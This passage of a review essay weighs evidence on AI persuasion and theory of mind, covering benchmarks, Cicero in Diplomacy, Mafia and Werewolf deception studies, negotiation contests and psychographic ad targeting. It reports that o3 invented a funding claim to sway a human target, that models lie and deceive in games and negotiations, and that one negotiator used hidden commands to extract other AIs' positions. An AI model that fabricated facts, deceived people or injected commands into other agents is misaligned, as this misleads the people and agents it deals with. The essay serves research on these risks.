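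Small models still make many errors on harder tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B from 2025. On 15-option questions, many about beliefs about other people's beliefs, the models were right 33% to 41% of the time, well above the 7% expected from guessing. On questions about mental states that change over several scenes, they scored between 13% and 36%, and the lowest score, from GPT-oss-20B, was about what guessing would give.

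### Knowing a belief and using it

A persuader needs to predict what someone will do because of a belief, and models can often identify the belief without being able to predict the action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips in it at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. They have since added newer models, including GPT-5 from August 2025.

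| Correct answers (%) | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, so it consistently treated characters like Mary as if they knew what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, because its reasoning left out whether the neighbor knew about the snake.

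One possible reason is that authors rarely mention a hidden snake unless somebody is going to find it, so a model trained on stories might predict the usual plot instead of the neighbor's behavior. The judgment scores may also look worse than they should, since "reasonable" could mean reasonable given the facts rather than given what Mary knew, but that wouldn't explain the errors in predicting behavior. GPT-5 predicted behavior less accurately than o1-preview, which came out a year earlier, so newer models did not steadily improve.

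When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about the character's awareness by including it in the prompt, the model's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved with the reminder but still got only 42.2% of the judgments right. This resembles the earlier finding that Mistral-7B's internal state contained information about characters' beliefs that the model mostly failed to apply.

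Saxena and colleagues asked whether such models lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it and fail to use it. In their test, Llama-3.1-8B recognized 99.4% of mental states but predicted only 28.9% of behaviors. A reminder raised its behavior score to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model an answered example, rather than training on it, also improved its behavior predictions but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The researchers conclude that some of the failures are fixable, but they don't claim that the model had the ability all along. The size of the gap also depends on the procedure, since Gu's team measured 88.1% for mental states and 38.5% for behaviors with the same model.

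### Finding out what a target knows and wants

All of these tests put the relevant information in a story, but a persuader often has to ask for it. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether models ask. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which can raise, lower or not affect three outcomes. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects and has its own likes and dislikes.

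The table shows an invented game about ocean energy in which the target likes all three outcomes. The target doesn't yet know the effects in brackets, so it counts them as zero.

| Proposal | Energy | Marine life | Local income | Total from known effects | Total from all effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | (+1) | (+1) | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | (−1) | +1 | 1 | 0 |

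The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target initially prefers C, but would choose B if it knew everything. The persuader should therefore reveal that A increases energy production and that C harms marine life, and say nothing about B. A then has a total of 1, and B and C each have 0. Revealing only the fact about A would leave A tied with C, and the target would keep its original choice. If the target disliked energy production, that fact would count against A, so the persuader has to know what the target wants before choosing what to reveal.

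The target was a simple program that always chose the proposal with the highest total. It disclosed its knowledge and preferences only when asked, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuader could see this information in the "revealed" condition but had to ask for it in the "hidden" condition, with eight messages per game.

Revealing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary and two ruin the plan. If a persuader picks a fact at random six times, with repeats allowed, it has a 22% chance, or (7/9)⁶, of avoiding both harmful facts. If it avoids them, it has a 34% chance of having picked both necessary facts. Its overall chance of success is therefore 7.5%, and more or fewer picks would lower that rate. The researchers used a higher baseline of 10%.

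The 124 human participants won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, won 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden games its win rate was 11 percentage points below people's and did not significantly beat the baseline. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed 0.5.

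o1-preview could use questions when the game made them an obvious option. It won 80% of 20 games in a version where it had to choose explicitly, on each turn, between asking a question and revealing information. The human average covers a wide range, from participants who won every game to participants who won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many people had trouble with the instructions.

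### The same game with human targets

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They first kept the program from the earlier study as the target, then replaced it with people. In one experiment, they assigned preferences to the human targets and paid them to choose accordingly. In another, the targets followed their own.

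| Target | Persuader | Hidden games won (%) | Revealed games won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29 | 22 |
| Program | o3 | 6 | 65 |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34 | 35 |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51 | 66 |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37 | 54 |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43 | 94 |

o3 did badly in hidden games against the program but at least as well as human persuaders against people. Its leads over human persuaders were statistically significant only in the revealed games.

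o3 did not win the hidden games by getting better at finding out what targets wanted. With targets who had assigned preferences, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per hidden game and revealed 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in 2% of those games, whereas they persuaded 51% of the real targets. People often volunteered what they cared about, and some may have accepted o3's proposal when it seemed as good as their own choice.

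o3 also went beyond the facts of the game, which specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect an outcome. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 claimed that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The target ended up choosing o3's proposal. The program would have ignored this claim.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers excluded about half of the completed games with assigned preferences and 61% of those with people's own preferences, because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences on record. The 94% comes from only 18 games. When the researchers kept the excluded games, o3's lead over human persuaders in hidden games with targets' own preferences became significant, but its improvement from seeing those preferences was no longer significant. With human targets, the comparison with human persuaders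 is more informative than the one with the random baseline, because a person choosing among three proposals at random would pick the persuader's a third of the time.

### Whether pattern matching is enough

Ullman makes the strongest argument that success on these tests reflects pattern matching. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It scored above 99%, but the failure suggests it memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. Similarly, errors on the altered popcorn story should count for more than many correct answers to familiar stories. Ullman expected later models to pass his versions too, but argued that this wouldn't settle the question because models can train on published alterations, including his. A child's success is better evidence because children encounter far less language.

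One reply is that a persuader needs to predict people correctly but doesn't need to reason as a person would. Moore's team suggests that o3 relies on associations between cues and behavior, without representing beliefs as causes of behavior. Human persuaders also seem to take shortcuts. In hidden games, they asked the program an average of 6.1 questions but asked people with their own preferences only 1.3.

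This reply is convincing for cooperative strangers, but it holds only if the predictions are reliable. GPT-3.5 was wrong about what Sam believed, and GPT-5 was wrong about what characters like Mary would do in more than a third of cases. A cautious technician or an auditor who answers questions but volunteers little may be more like the program than like the study's human targets, and so may opponents in negotiation and bluffing games. Moore and colleagues suggest that people might persuade reflective targets better than o3 does, but they have not tested this. Newer models may also ask more questions, and o1-preview reached 80% when asking was an explicit option, which suggests that prompting or training could fix part of the weakness.

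## Negotiation and social-deduction games

Games test a model's grasp of people in a way that questions about a story can't, because players hide their aims and misjudging them can mean losing territory to a false ally or overpaying a seller. But scores also depend on tactics, arithmetic and luck, so a win doesn't prove that the winner understood or persuaded anyone. The best-studied example is Cicero, a system that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy.

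### How Cicero predicts and talks

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centers. They negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves at the same time. Players need allies because one player's units can support another's, but nothing forces anyone to keep a promise.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a planner, which predicts and chooses moves, with a language model, which writes messages. The planner starts from an imitation model that learned from online games how people tend to move, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone was unreliable, partly because such a model can learn accidental links between what people type and what they do. The planner therefore shifts its predictions toward moves that would benefit the player making them. It gives each possible move a weight:

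weight = probability from the imitation model × exp(value of the move ÷ λ)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A move's value is how well it should turn out for that player, and a higher λ means the planner predicts that people will stick more closely to their usual behavior.

Suppose England has promised to retreat, and the imitation model predicts an 80% chance of a retreat and a 20% chance of an attack. Attacking is worth 0.6 to England and retreating 0.4. The planner then estimates the chance of an attack at 23% if λ is 1, or 65% if λ is 0.1. In a real game, the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, so the planner repeats the calculation, updating its predictions for the other players each time. Cicero treats a promise as evidence about the player's next move, but gives it less weight if the player would gain by breaking it, without explicitly judging whether the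 message is a lie.

The planner then chooses a move for Cicero and, for the other player, the plausible move that would help Cicero most. Together these moves are the intent, and the language model writes a message to match. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, the message might ask for that help. The researchers trained the language model on messages from 40,408 human games, using software to label each message with the moves it implied. Filters remove many of the generated messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

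In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, the planner predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and Cicero pulled its fleet back. When England refused, the planner predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and Cicero attacked too. When England demanded that Cicero also move its armies out of two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

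Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell opponents that they were playing an AI, and none of the messages during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

### Winning without persuading

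The league results don't show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by moving well. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 24 games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. Cicero also ended with more supply centers on average than people who played the same country. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

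Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient hadn't planned the move but made it after the conversation. Software found attempts to persuade in about 8% of messages, for both people and Cicero. The table shows how often these attempts succeeded.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
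|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded about half as often as suggestions from other people. The software that identified the successes missed more than a quarter of the real ones, and about a fifth of those it reported were false, but these errors probably don't explain so large a gap.

Distrust might explain part of it. These players knew an AI was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players it controlled. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet by a rough automatic count, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people did. The same messages might have worked better if the players had thought a person wrote them.

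Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages. Allowing only messages about moves worked best, but it added just 0.2 supply centers compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers. Messages may matter more in games with people, since copies of Cicero were harder to persuade than people were.

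Cicero's model of other players was therefore mainly in the planner and the imitation model. The language model that wrote the messages was given an intent and didn't need to infer what anyone wanted. The whole system responded to what people said, as the truce example shows, but it could also benefit from a correct prediction without changing anyone's mind, for example by defending against an attack it predicted.

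Much of what Cicero needed was knowledge of people in general. Even in versions of Diplomacy without conversation, an earlier system that learned only by playing against itself did badly with people because it didn't follow their conventions. Cicero could do little to learn more about an individual through conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how messages would affect the current turn, not a relationship over the game. It also had little control over when to ask a question or reveal information.

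### Deceiving other players

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a secret minority who know each other's identities kill one player each night. By day, everyone discusses who might belong to the minority and votes to remove a suspect. Among Us adds tasks that the majority must complete. In Avalon, players send small groups on quests, and a hidden Evil team tries to join these groups and make the quests fail.

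If the hidden side wins often, its members may be good at deceiving, or their opponents may be bad at detecting deception. When language models played each other in *CaM-Wolf* (2026), the werewolves won notably more often than the villagers, whichever model played. The researchers think this is mainly because the models struggle to weigh incomplete information. A high win rate for AI werewolves is therefore weak evidence that they could fool people.

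Better models seem to deceive other models more successfully. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a game with one secret killer. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it was more persuasive in the discussions. But in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) found that AI agents playing 1,100 games of Among Us mostly deceived by being evasive rather than lying outright. They did this more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

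*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and tried to name the two mafia members in each game. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the AI games and 59% of the human games, compared with 38% and 40% for random guessing.

The study provides weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The AI players' messages averaged 110 words and the people's 6, so the detector was given very different kinds of conversation. The percentages also include each game several times, at the end of successive days, and the detector did better on the AI transcripts at the end of the fourth day. No person tried to identify the AI mafia, so the study doesn't show whether people would have found them harder to catch.

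Games with people are more informative. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) added one AI player, running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, to each of 21 Mafia games with 64 people in total. It won about as often as the human players, both as a mafia member and as a bystander. But Mafia is a team game with about eight players, so one player's skill has a limited effect on the result. If the roles were random, the AI player would also have been in the mafia in only about five games. After each game, the human players tried to name the AI player and were right 59.6% of the time, compared with about 15% for random guessing. The researchers nevertheless present this as a sign that people struggled to identify the AI player.

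An earlier Werewolf study, *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), had 160 human participants. Its agent combined a language model with a strategy learned through repeated play, and it won about as often as a person did when the other six players were human. Those players knew which player was the AI, so its success did not depend on passing as a person.

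### Detecting deception

A system that plays only on the honest side gives a clearer test of detection. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) built one for Avalon, called GRAIL, in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. They illustrate the reasoning the game requires with an example in which two of five players are Evil, and a quest can fail only if an Evil player takes part. Alice and Bob go on one quest and Carol and Dave on another, and both fail. Each pair must include one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. Small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, failed to work this out. The full-size model could solve it, but larger models also had trouble in longer games.

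GRAIL does these calculations with a separate statistical model, trained on moves from more than 100,000 games. The language model reads the chat and judges only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same, then writes GRAIL's messages. Under a fixed rule, GRAIL proposes or approves a party only if every member is more likely to be Good than Evil.

In games against AI opponents, teams of GRAIL agents won 75% of the time, teams of the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, and teams of OpenAI's o4-mini won 40%. With only 80 games for each, the gap between GRAIL and DeepSeek-R1 is too small to show which is better. In a study with novice human players, GRAIL won 67% of the time. Like Cicero, GRAIL succeeded partly because it had a model of other players outside the language model, built from records of what players had done. But DeepSeek-R1's result suggests that a large enough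 language model can do much of this modeling itself, though it needs more computation.

### What predicts a good deal

In a negotiation, each side wants to know what the other would accept and usually has a reason to hide its own limit. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job.

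Negotiators whose instructions emphasized warmth reached more deals but got less from each one than colder negotiators did. Those whose instructions emphasized dominance got more from each deal. The warm negotiators still did better overall in the lease and job negotiations because fewer of their negotiations ended without a deal. As a hypothetical example, a negotiator that reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations and gets 45 points from each deal averages 40.5 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and gets 55 points from each averages 33.

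In a negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI negotiator with the best overall results was instructed to prepare systematically by working out its own goals and limits, what each item was worth, what the other side probably wanted and which strategy to use. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied. Thinking about the other side was only one part of this preparation, so the result doesn't show how much that part contributed. Another negotiator claimed the most value by using hidden commands to make other AI systems reveal their positions, which wouldn't work on people. The competition also included negotiations with people, but the researchers were still collecting those results.

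The best evidence from negotiations with people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which business students negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The "pie" is what the two sides gain together by making a deal instead of walking away. Suppose a seller could sell a property to someone else for $100,000, and the buyer could get an equally good one for $150,000. The pie is $50,000, and a price of $120,000 gives 40% of it to the seller and 60% to the buyer.

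In 68 negotiations with the students over the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the value being divided. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so part of its lead could come from that role. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, it took 46.2%, close enough to an even split that the difference could be due to chance.

The job negotiation depends more than the price negotiation on finding out what the other side wants. In a made-up example, a candidate gets 60 points for a high salary and 20 for a late start, while the recruiter gets 20 points for a low salary and 60 for an early start. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 40 points. If the candidate gets the salary and the recruiter gets the start date, each gets 60, but they first have to discover that their priorities differ. GPT-5 had a clear lead only in the price negotiation, where both sides already know that one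 wants to pay less and the other wants to be paid more. That would fit a system that bargains well without understanding the other person particularly well. However, the students had extra coaching just before the job negotiation, which may be why they did better.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models negotiate better when made to track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round. Copies of the same model negotiated with each other over a different job offer. Tracking and planning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.4% to 86.0% of the largest possible combined payoff, but GPT-5 only from 96.0% to 97.0%. Pairs of students averaged 87.4%. GPT-5 may already infer preferences well without being told to, at least when it faces a copy of itself. Tracking and planning also didn't significantly increase GPT-5's share in the price negotiations with students.

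Lying helped slightly in negotiations between different models. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, though other models judged what counted as a lie. A more capable model doesn't always get a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain negotiations between models, a more capable buyer reached more balanced deals instead.

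### Whether success in games carries over

These skills may not carry over outside games, mainly because a game supplies much of the information a persuader would normally have to discover. Cicero's planner could estimate what an attack was worth to England because everyone in Diplomacy wants supply centers. GRAIL had the number of Evil players. Someone trying to get a technician to reset a password has no list of the technician's possible moves, and may not know whether the technician cares more about being helpful or about keeping his job. The persuader has to find this out, and o1-preview and o3 asked too few questions in the MindGames experiments.

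Cicero could use a correct prediction about other players to choose a better move, even if it persuaded nobody. But outside a game, a persuader who needs one particular auditor's approval has to change that person's decision, and Cicero was much worse at changing people's plans than at winning.

On the other hand, games may underestimate how persuasive a system would be elsewhere. People who play Diplomacy or Mafia expect others to lie to them, and in several of these studies they also knew that one player was an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is probably less suspicious. A Diplomacy player who follows bad advice can also lose the game, while someone who changes their mind about a distant policy may lose nothing.

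Results from negotiation games should carry over to ordinary life most directly, because people already haggle over prices and contracts. Walmart began using an AI system to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. But the students' instructions in *PieArena* specified what each outcome was worth to them, while real negotiators are often unsure what they want and may change their minds as they talk. A persuader could exploit that uncertainty, but an exercise with fixed payoffs can't measure how well.

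Cicero's poor record at persuasion comes from a small language model built in 2022, and GPT-5's results suggest that newer systems negotiate much better. But GPT-5's share of the pie doesn't show how often it changed what a student had planned to accept, so it can't be compared directly with Cicero's 10.9%. Debates are closer to ordinary persuasion, because a debater can succeed only by changing what people think.

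## Psychographic targeting run by humans

Years before chatbots could argue with people, advertisers and political campaigns tried to persuade people by inferring their personalities from data. This is called psychographic microtargeting. Microtargeting means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them, and it is psychographic when the data are personality traits. The persuader first infers a trait, such as extraversion, then picks a message that should suit people who have it.

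### Personality from Facebook likes

Facebook users can "like" pages about bands, brands, hobbies and politicians. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used these likes to predict the traits of 58,466 American volunteers. Many had taken a personality questionnaire through a Facebook app called myPersonality, so the researchers could check their predictions.

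The researchers built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 likes, entering 1 if the volunteer had that like and 0 if not. They used a standard technique to condense the columns into 100 scores, each summarizing likes that tend to occur together. For each trait, they fitted a formula that predicts the trait from a weighted sum of these scores, then tested it on volunteers left out of the fitting.

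For traits with two categories, they measured how often the formula could tell which of two people belonged to which category. It was right for 93% of pairs of a man and a woman and 85% of pairs of a Democrat and a Republican. A persuader guessing a single voter's party has a harder task, because there is no second person to compare. If the scores within each party follow bell curves of the same width and the parties are equally large, a formula that is right for 85% of pairs would classify about 77% of individual voters correctly.

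The difference is much larger for rare traits. The formula could tell a gay man from a straight man in 88% of pairs, but only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. Under the same assumption about bell curves, a cutoff that flags half of the gay men in a group of 1,000 men would flag about 22 gay men and 46 straight men, so about two thirds of the men flagged would be labeled wrongly.

Personality was harder to predict than party. The correlation with questionnaire scores was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other three traits. Using predictions with a correlation of 0.40 to divide people into an outgoing half and a reserved half would put about 63% in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Kosinski and colleagues point out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the questionnaire twice. But a retest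 correlation of 0.50 also means the questionnaire was an unreliable measure of openness, so a prediction could do nearly as well as a retest and still be wrong about many people.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared computer predictions of personality with ratings by people who knew the volunteers. Among 86,220 volunteers, predictions from Facebook likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, while ratings by their Facebook friends had a correlation of 0.49. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, a computer with 300 likes could judge personality more accurately than a spouse.

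The computer that outdid a spouse had a correlation of 0.56, so its typical error was still about 83% as large as if it had guessed the average for everyone. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found lower correlations, from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. GPT-4's correlation of 0.31 from status updates is near the bottom of that range, so a language model did not obviously improve on the older method.

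### Matching ads to personality

A weak prediction may still be useful to an advertiser who can reach millions of people. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this with real Facebook ads. Facebook let advertisers choose users by their likes but not by their personality, so the researchers looked up which likes were typical of people at either end of a trait. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introverts, and "Making People Laugh" indicated extraverts. The researchers argue that a persuader with more data could do better, since they used only one like per person. But they chose likes from the extremes, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

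The first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and aimed each kind at both groups. Over seven days, the ads reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness. It reached 84,176 people, and 500 of them installed the app. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the researchers' counts.

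| Audience | Ad written for this audience | Ad written for the opposite audience |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (purchases) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (installs) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (installs) | 478 | 537 |

Overall, people who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the retailer and 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw a mismatched one. Matching the beauty ads added about five purchases per 100,000 women. That gain may be valuable to a retailer, but it is of little use to a persuader who needs to convince one particular person.

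Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) object in *Psychological targeting* that the experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones. No sensible advertiser would deliberately send extraverts an ad for introverts, so the realistic alternative is to send everyone the same ad. The counts allow a rough version of that comparison. If the two audiences were equally large, sending everyone the introvert ad would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, against 15.1 for matching. This reduces matching's advantage from 54% to 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

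For the crossword app, matching had no advantage over sending everyone the better ad. People with high openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad for people with low openness, so sending that ad to everyone would have produced about 746 installs per 100,000, against 717 for matching. But an advertiser who can't test the ads beforehand wouldn't know which one to send. Compared with picking one of the two ads at random, matching would have produced about 20% more purchases or installs in both experiments. In *Reply to Sharp et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) maintain that the effects are robust.

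A third experiment did use a company's standard ad as the comparison, this time for a puzzle game. The target audience, fans of similar games, was unusually introverted. The researchers replaced the company's slogan about intense action with one about winding down after a hard day, and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of people reached. The calmer slogan might have been better for everybody, though the researchers report evidence that this wasn't the whole explanation.

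### Who saw the ads

Other critics objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the ads at random. An ad platform tries to show each ad to the users most likely to respond, so the people who saw a matching ad may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to personality. The same person could also have seen several versions.

Suppose half the women in an audience are keen buyers of cosmetics, who make 2 purchases per 10,000 ads shown to them, while the rest make 0.5. Facebook shows one ad to a group that is 80% keen buyers and another to a group that is 40% keen buyers. The first ad produces 1.7 purchases per 10,000 showings and the second 1.1, so the first looks 55% more effective even though both are equally persuasive.

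Matz and colleagues replied, in *Reply to Eckles et al*, that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general but are unlikely to explain their results. The reply has some force because, to explain the results, bias from the algorithm would have to favor the introvert ad among introverts and the extravert ad among extraverts. An algorithm that found better customers for one of the ads would have raised that ad's sales in both audiences.

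One result of the beauty campaign still fits the objection. Women were no more likely to click on a matching ad than on a mismatched one, but 4.6% of clicks on matching ads led to a purchase, compared with 3.0% of clicks on mismatched ads. The matching ad may have attracted women who were readier to buy, or Facebook may have shown it to such women in the first place, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

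The platforms' own experiments can have the same problem. According to *The A-B Test Deception*, the targeting algorithm keeps working after the random assignment, so each ad can still reach a different mix of users. The experiments by Matz and colleagues therefore suggest that matching can help sell cheap products, but they can't establish by how much.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made psychographic targeting famous. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success in 2016 at getting voters to switch candidates by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. *Is the Use of Personality Based Psychometrics by Cambridge Analytical* recounts press reports that the company used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of 230 million Americans.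 The company closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

The most thorough account of Cambridge Analytica's data comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct how the company had processed people's information. In its concluding letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters, and combined it with Facebook data that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had collected through an app.

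By one estimate, the company bought over 130 billion data points, or about 565 per person if spread evenly over 230 million people. Each digital twin in the study by Peng and colleagues was based on a similar number of answers, 500, and those answers predicted people's responses hardly better than 14 demographic facts did. Commercial records are a different kind of data and might be more or less useful, but the size of the collection is not evidence that the company could predict how a voter would react.

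Cambridge Analytica built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff were concerned about its leaders' public claims. The ICO, the regulator that investigated the company, considered the models exaggerated and probably inaccurate, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. The investigation concerned data protection and didn't measure whether the company's ads changed anyone's vote, so it undermines the company's claims but doesn't prove that the ads had no effect.

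Accounts of the company's role in the Brexit referendum differ. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* lists Vote Leave among the company's campaigns, while the ICO found no involvement in the referendum beyond early inquiries about data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the European Union. The regulator had the company's servers, so its account is better supported.

Vote Leave used AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm with links to Cambridge Analytica. AggregateIQ gave data from the campaign to Facebook, which used its standard tools to find other users who resembled the people in the data. For some campaigns, the firm selected users only by age, location, gender and interests. The microtargeting the regulator described did not require personality scores.

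### How little campaigns change votes

Political persuasion is much harder than the company's claims suggested, even with an accurate model. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman argue in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They combined 40 earlier field experiments and found an average effect of zero. Their own nine experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, also had an average effect of zero.

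This finding is a serious problem for the argument from cosmetics to elections, because if matching multiplies a message's effect by 1.54, an effect of zero stays zero. But the finding is about the average effect on choice of candidate in a general election, when most voters know which party they support. It doesn't rule out larger effects on opinions about a policy, or on a few unusual voters.

Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organization Working America did find persuadable voters. Early in the campaign, it ran experiments to see which voters responded to its conversations, a method that doesn't require a theory of their personalities. The same groups remained persuadable until Election Day. In one state, using these results to choose whom to talk to gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polling, experience and intuition.

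Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) writes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that research consistently finds advertisements have small, uniform effects. If every group responds alike, a campaign gains nothing by changing who sees an ad.

Some research suggests that people with different personalities respond differently to ads. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political ads matched to personality were more persuasive than untargeted ones, even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. How much this helps a campaign depends on what it would have done otherwise, because a campaign can also test its ads to find one that works well on everybody. Many campaigns run such tests. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments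 in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people.

### The gain from a second trait

A 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues used this tougher comparison. According to MIT News' *Study*, some of the more than 23,000 participants first watched video ads about one of two policies, an immigration bill or a universal basic income, while a control group received only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on people with given characteristics.

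They then tested the strategies on over 5,000 new people. Some saw the ad that had done best overall, some saw a random ad, and others saw the ad the model chose for them based on one to four of their characteristics.

In the main comparison, choosing each person's ad by one characteristic, such as party, was 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. That advantage is substantial, but if the best single ad moved people by 2 points, targeted ads would move them by only 3.4. Using more characteristics, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing. The advantage differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign.

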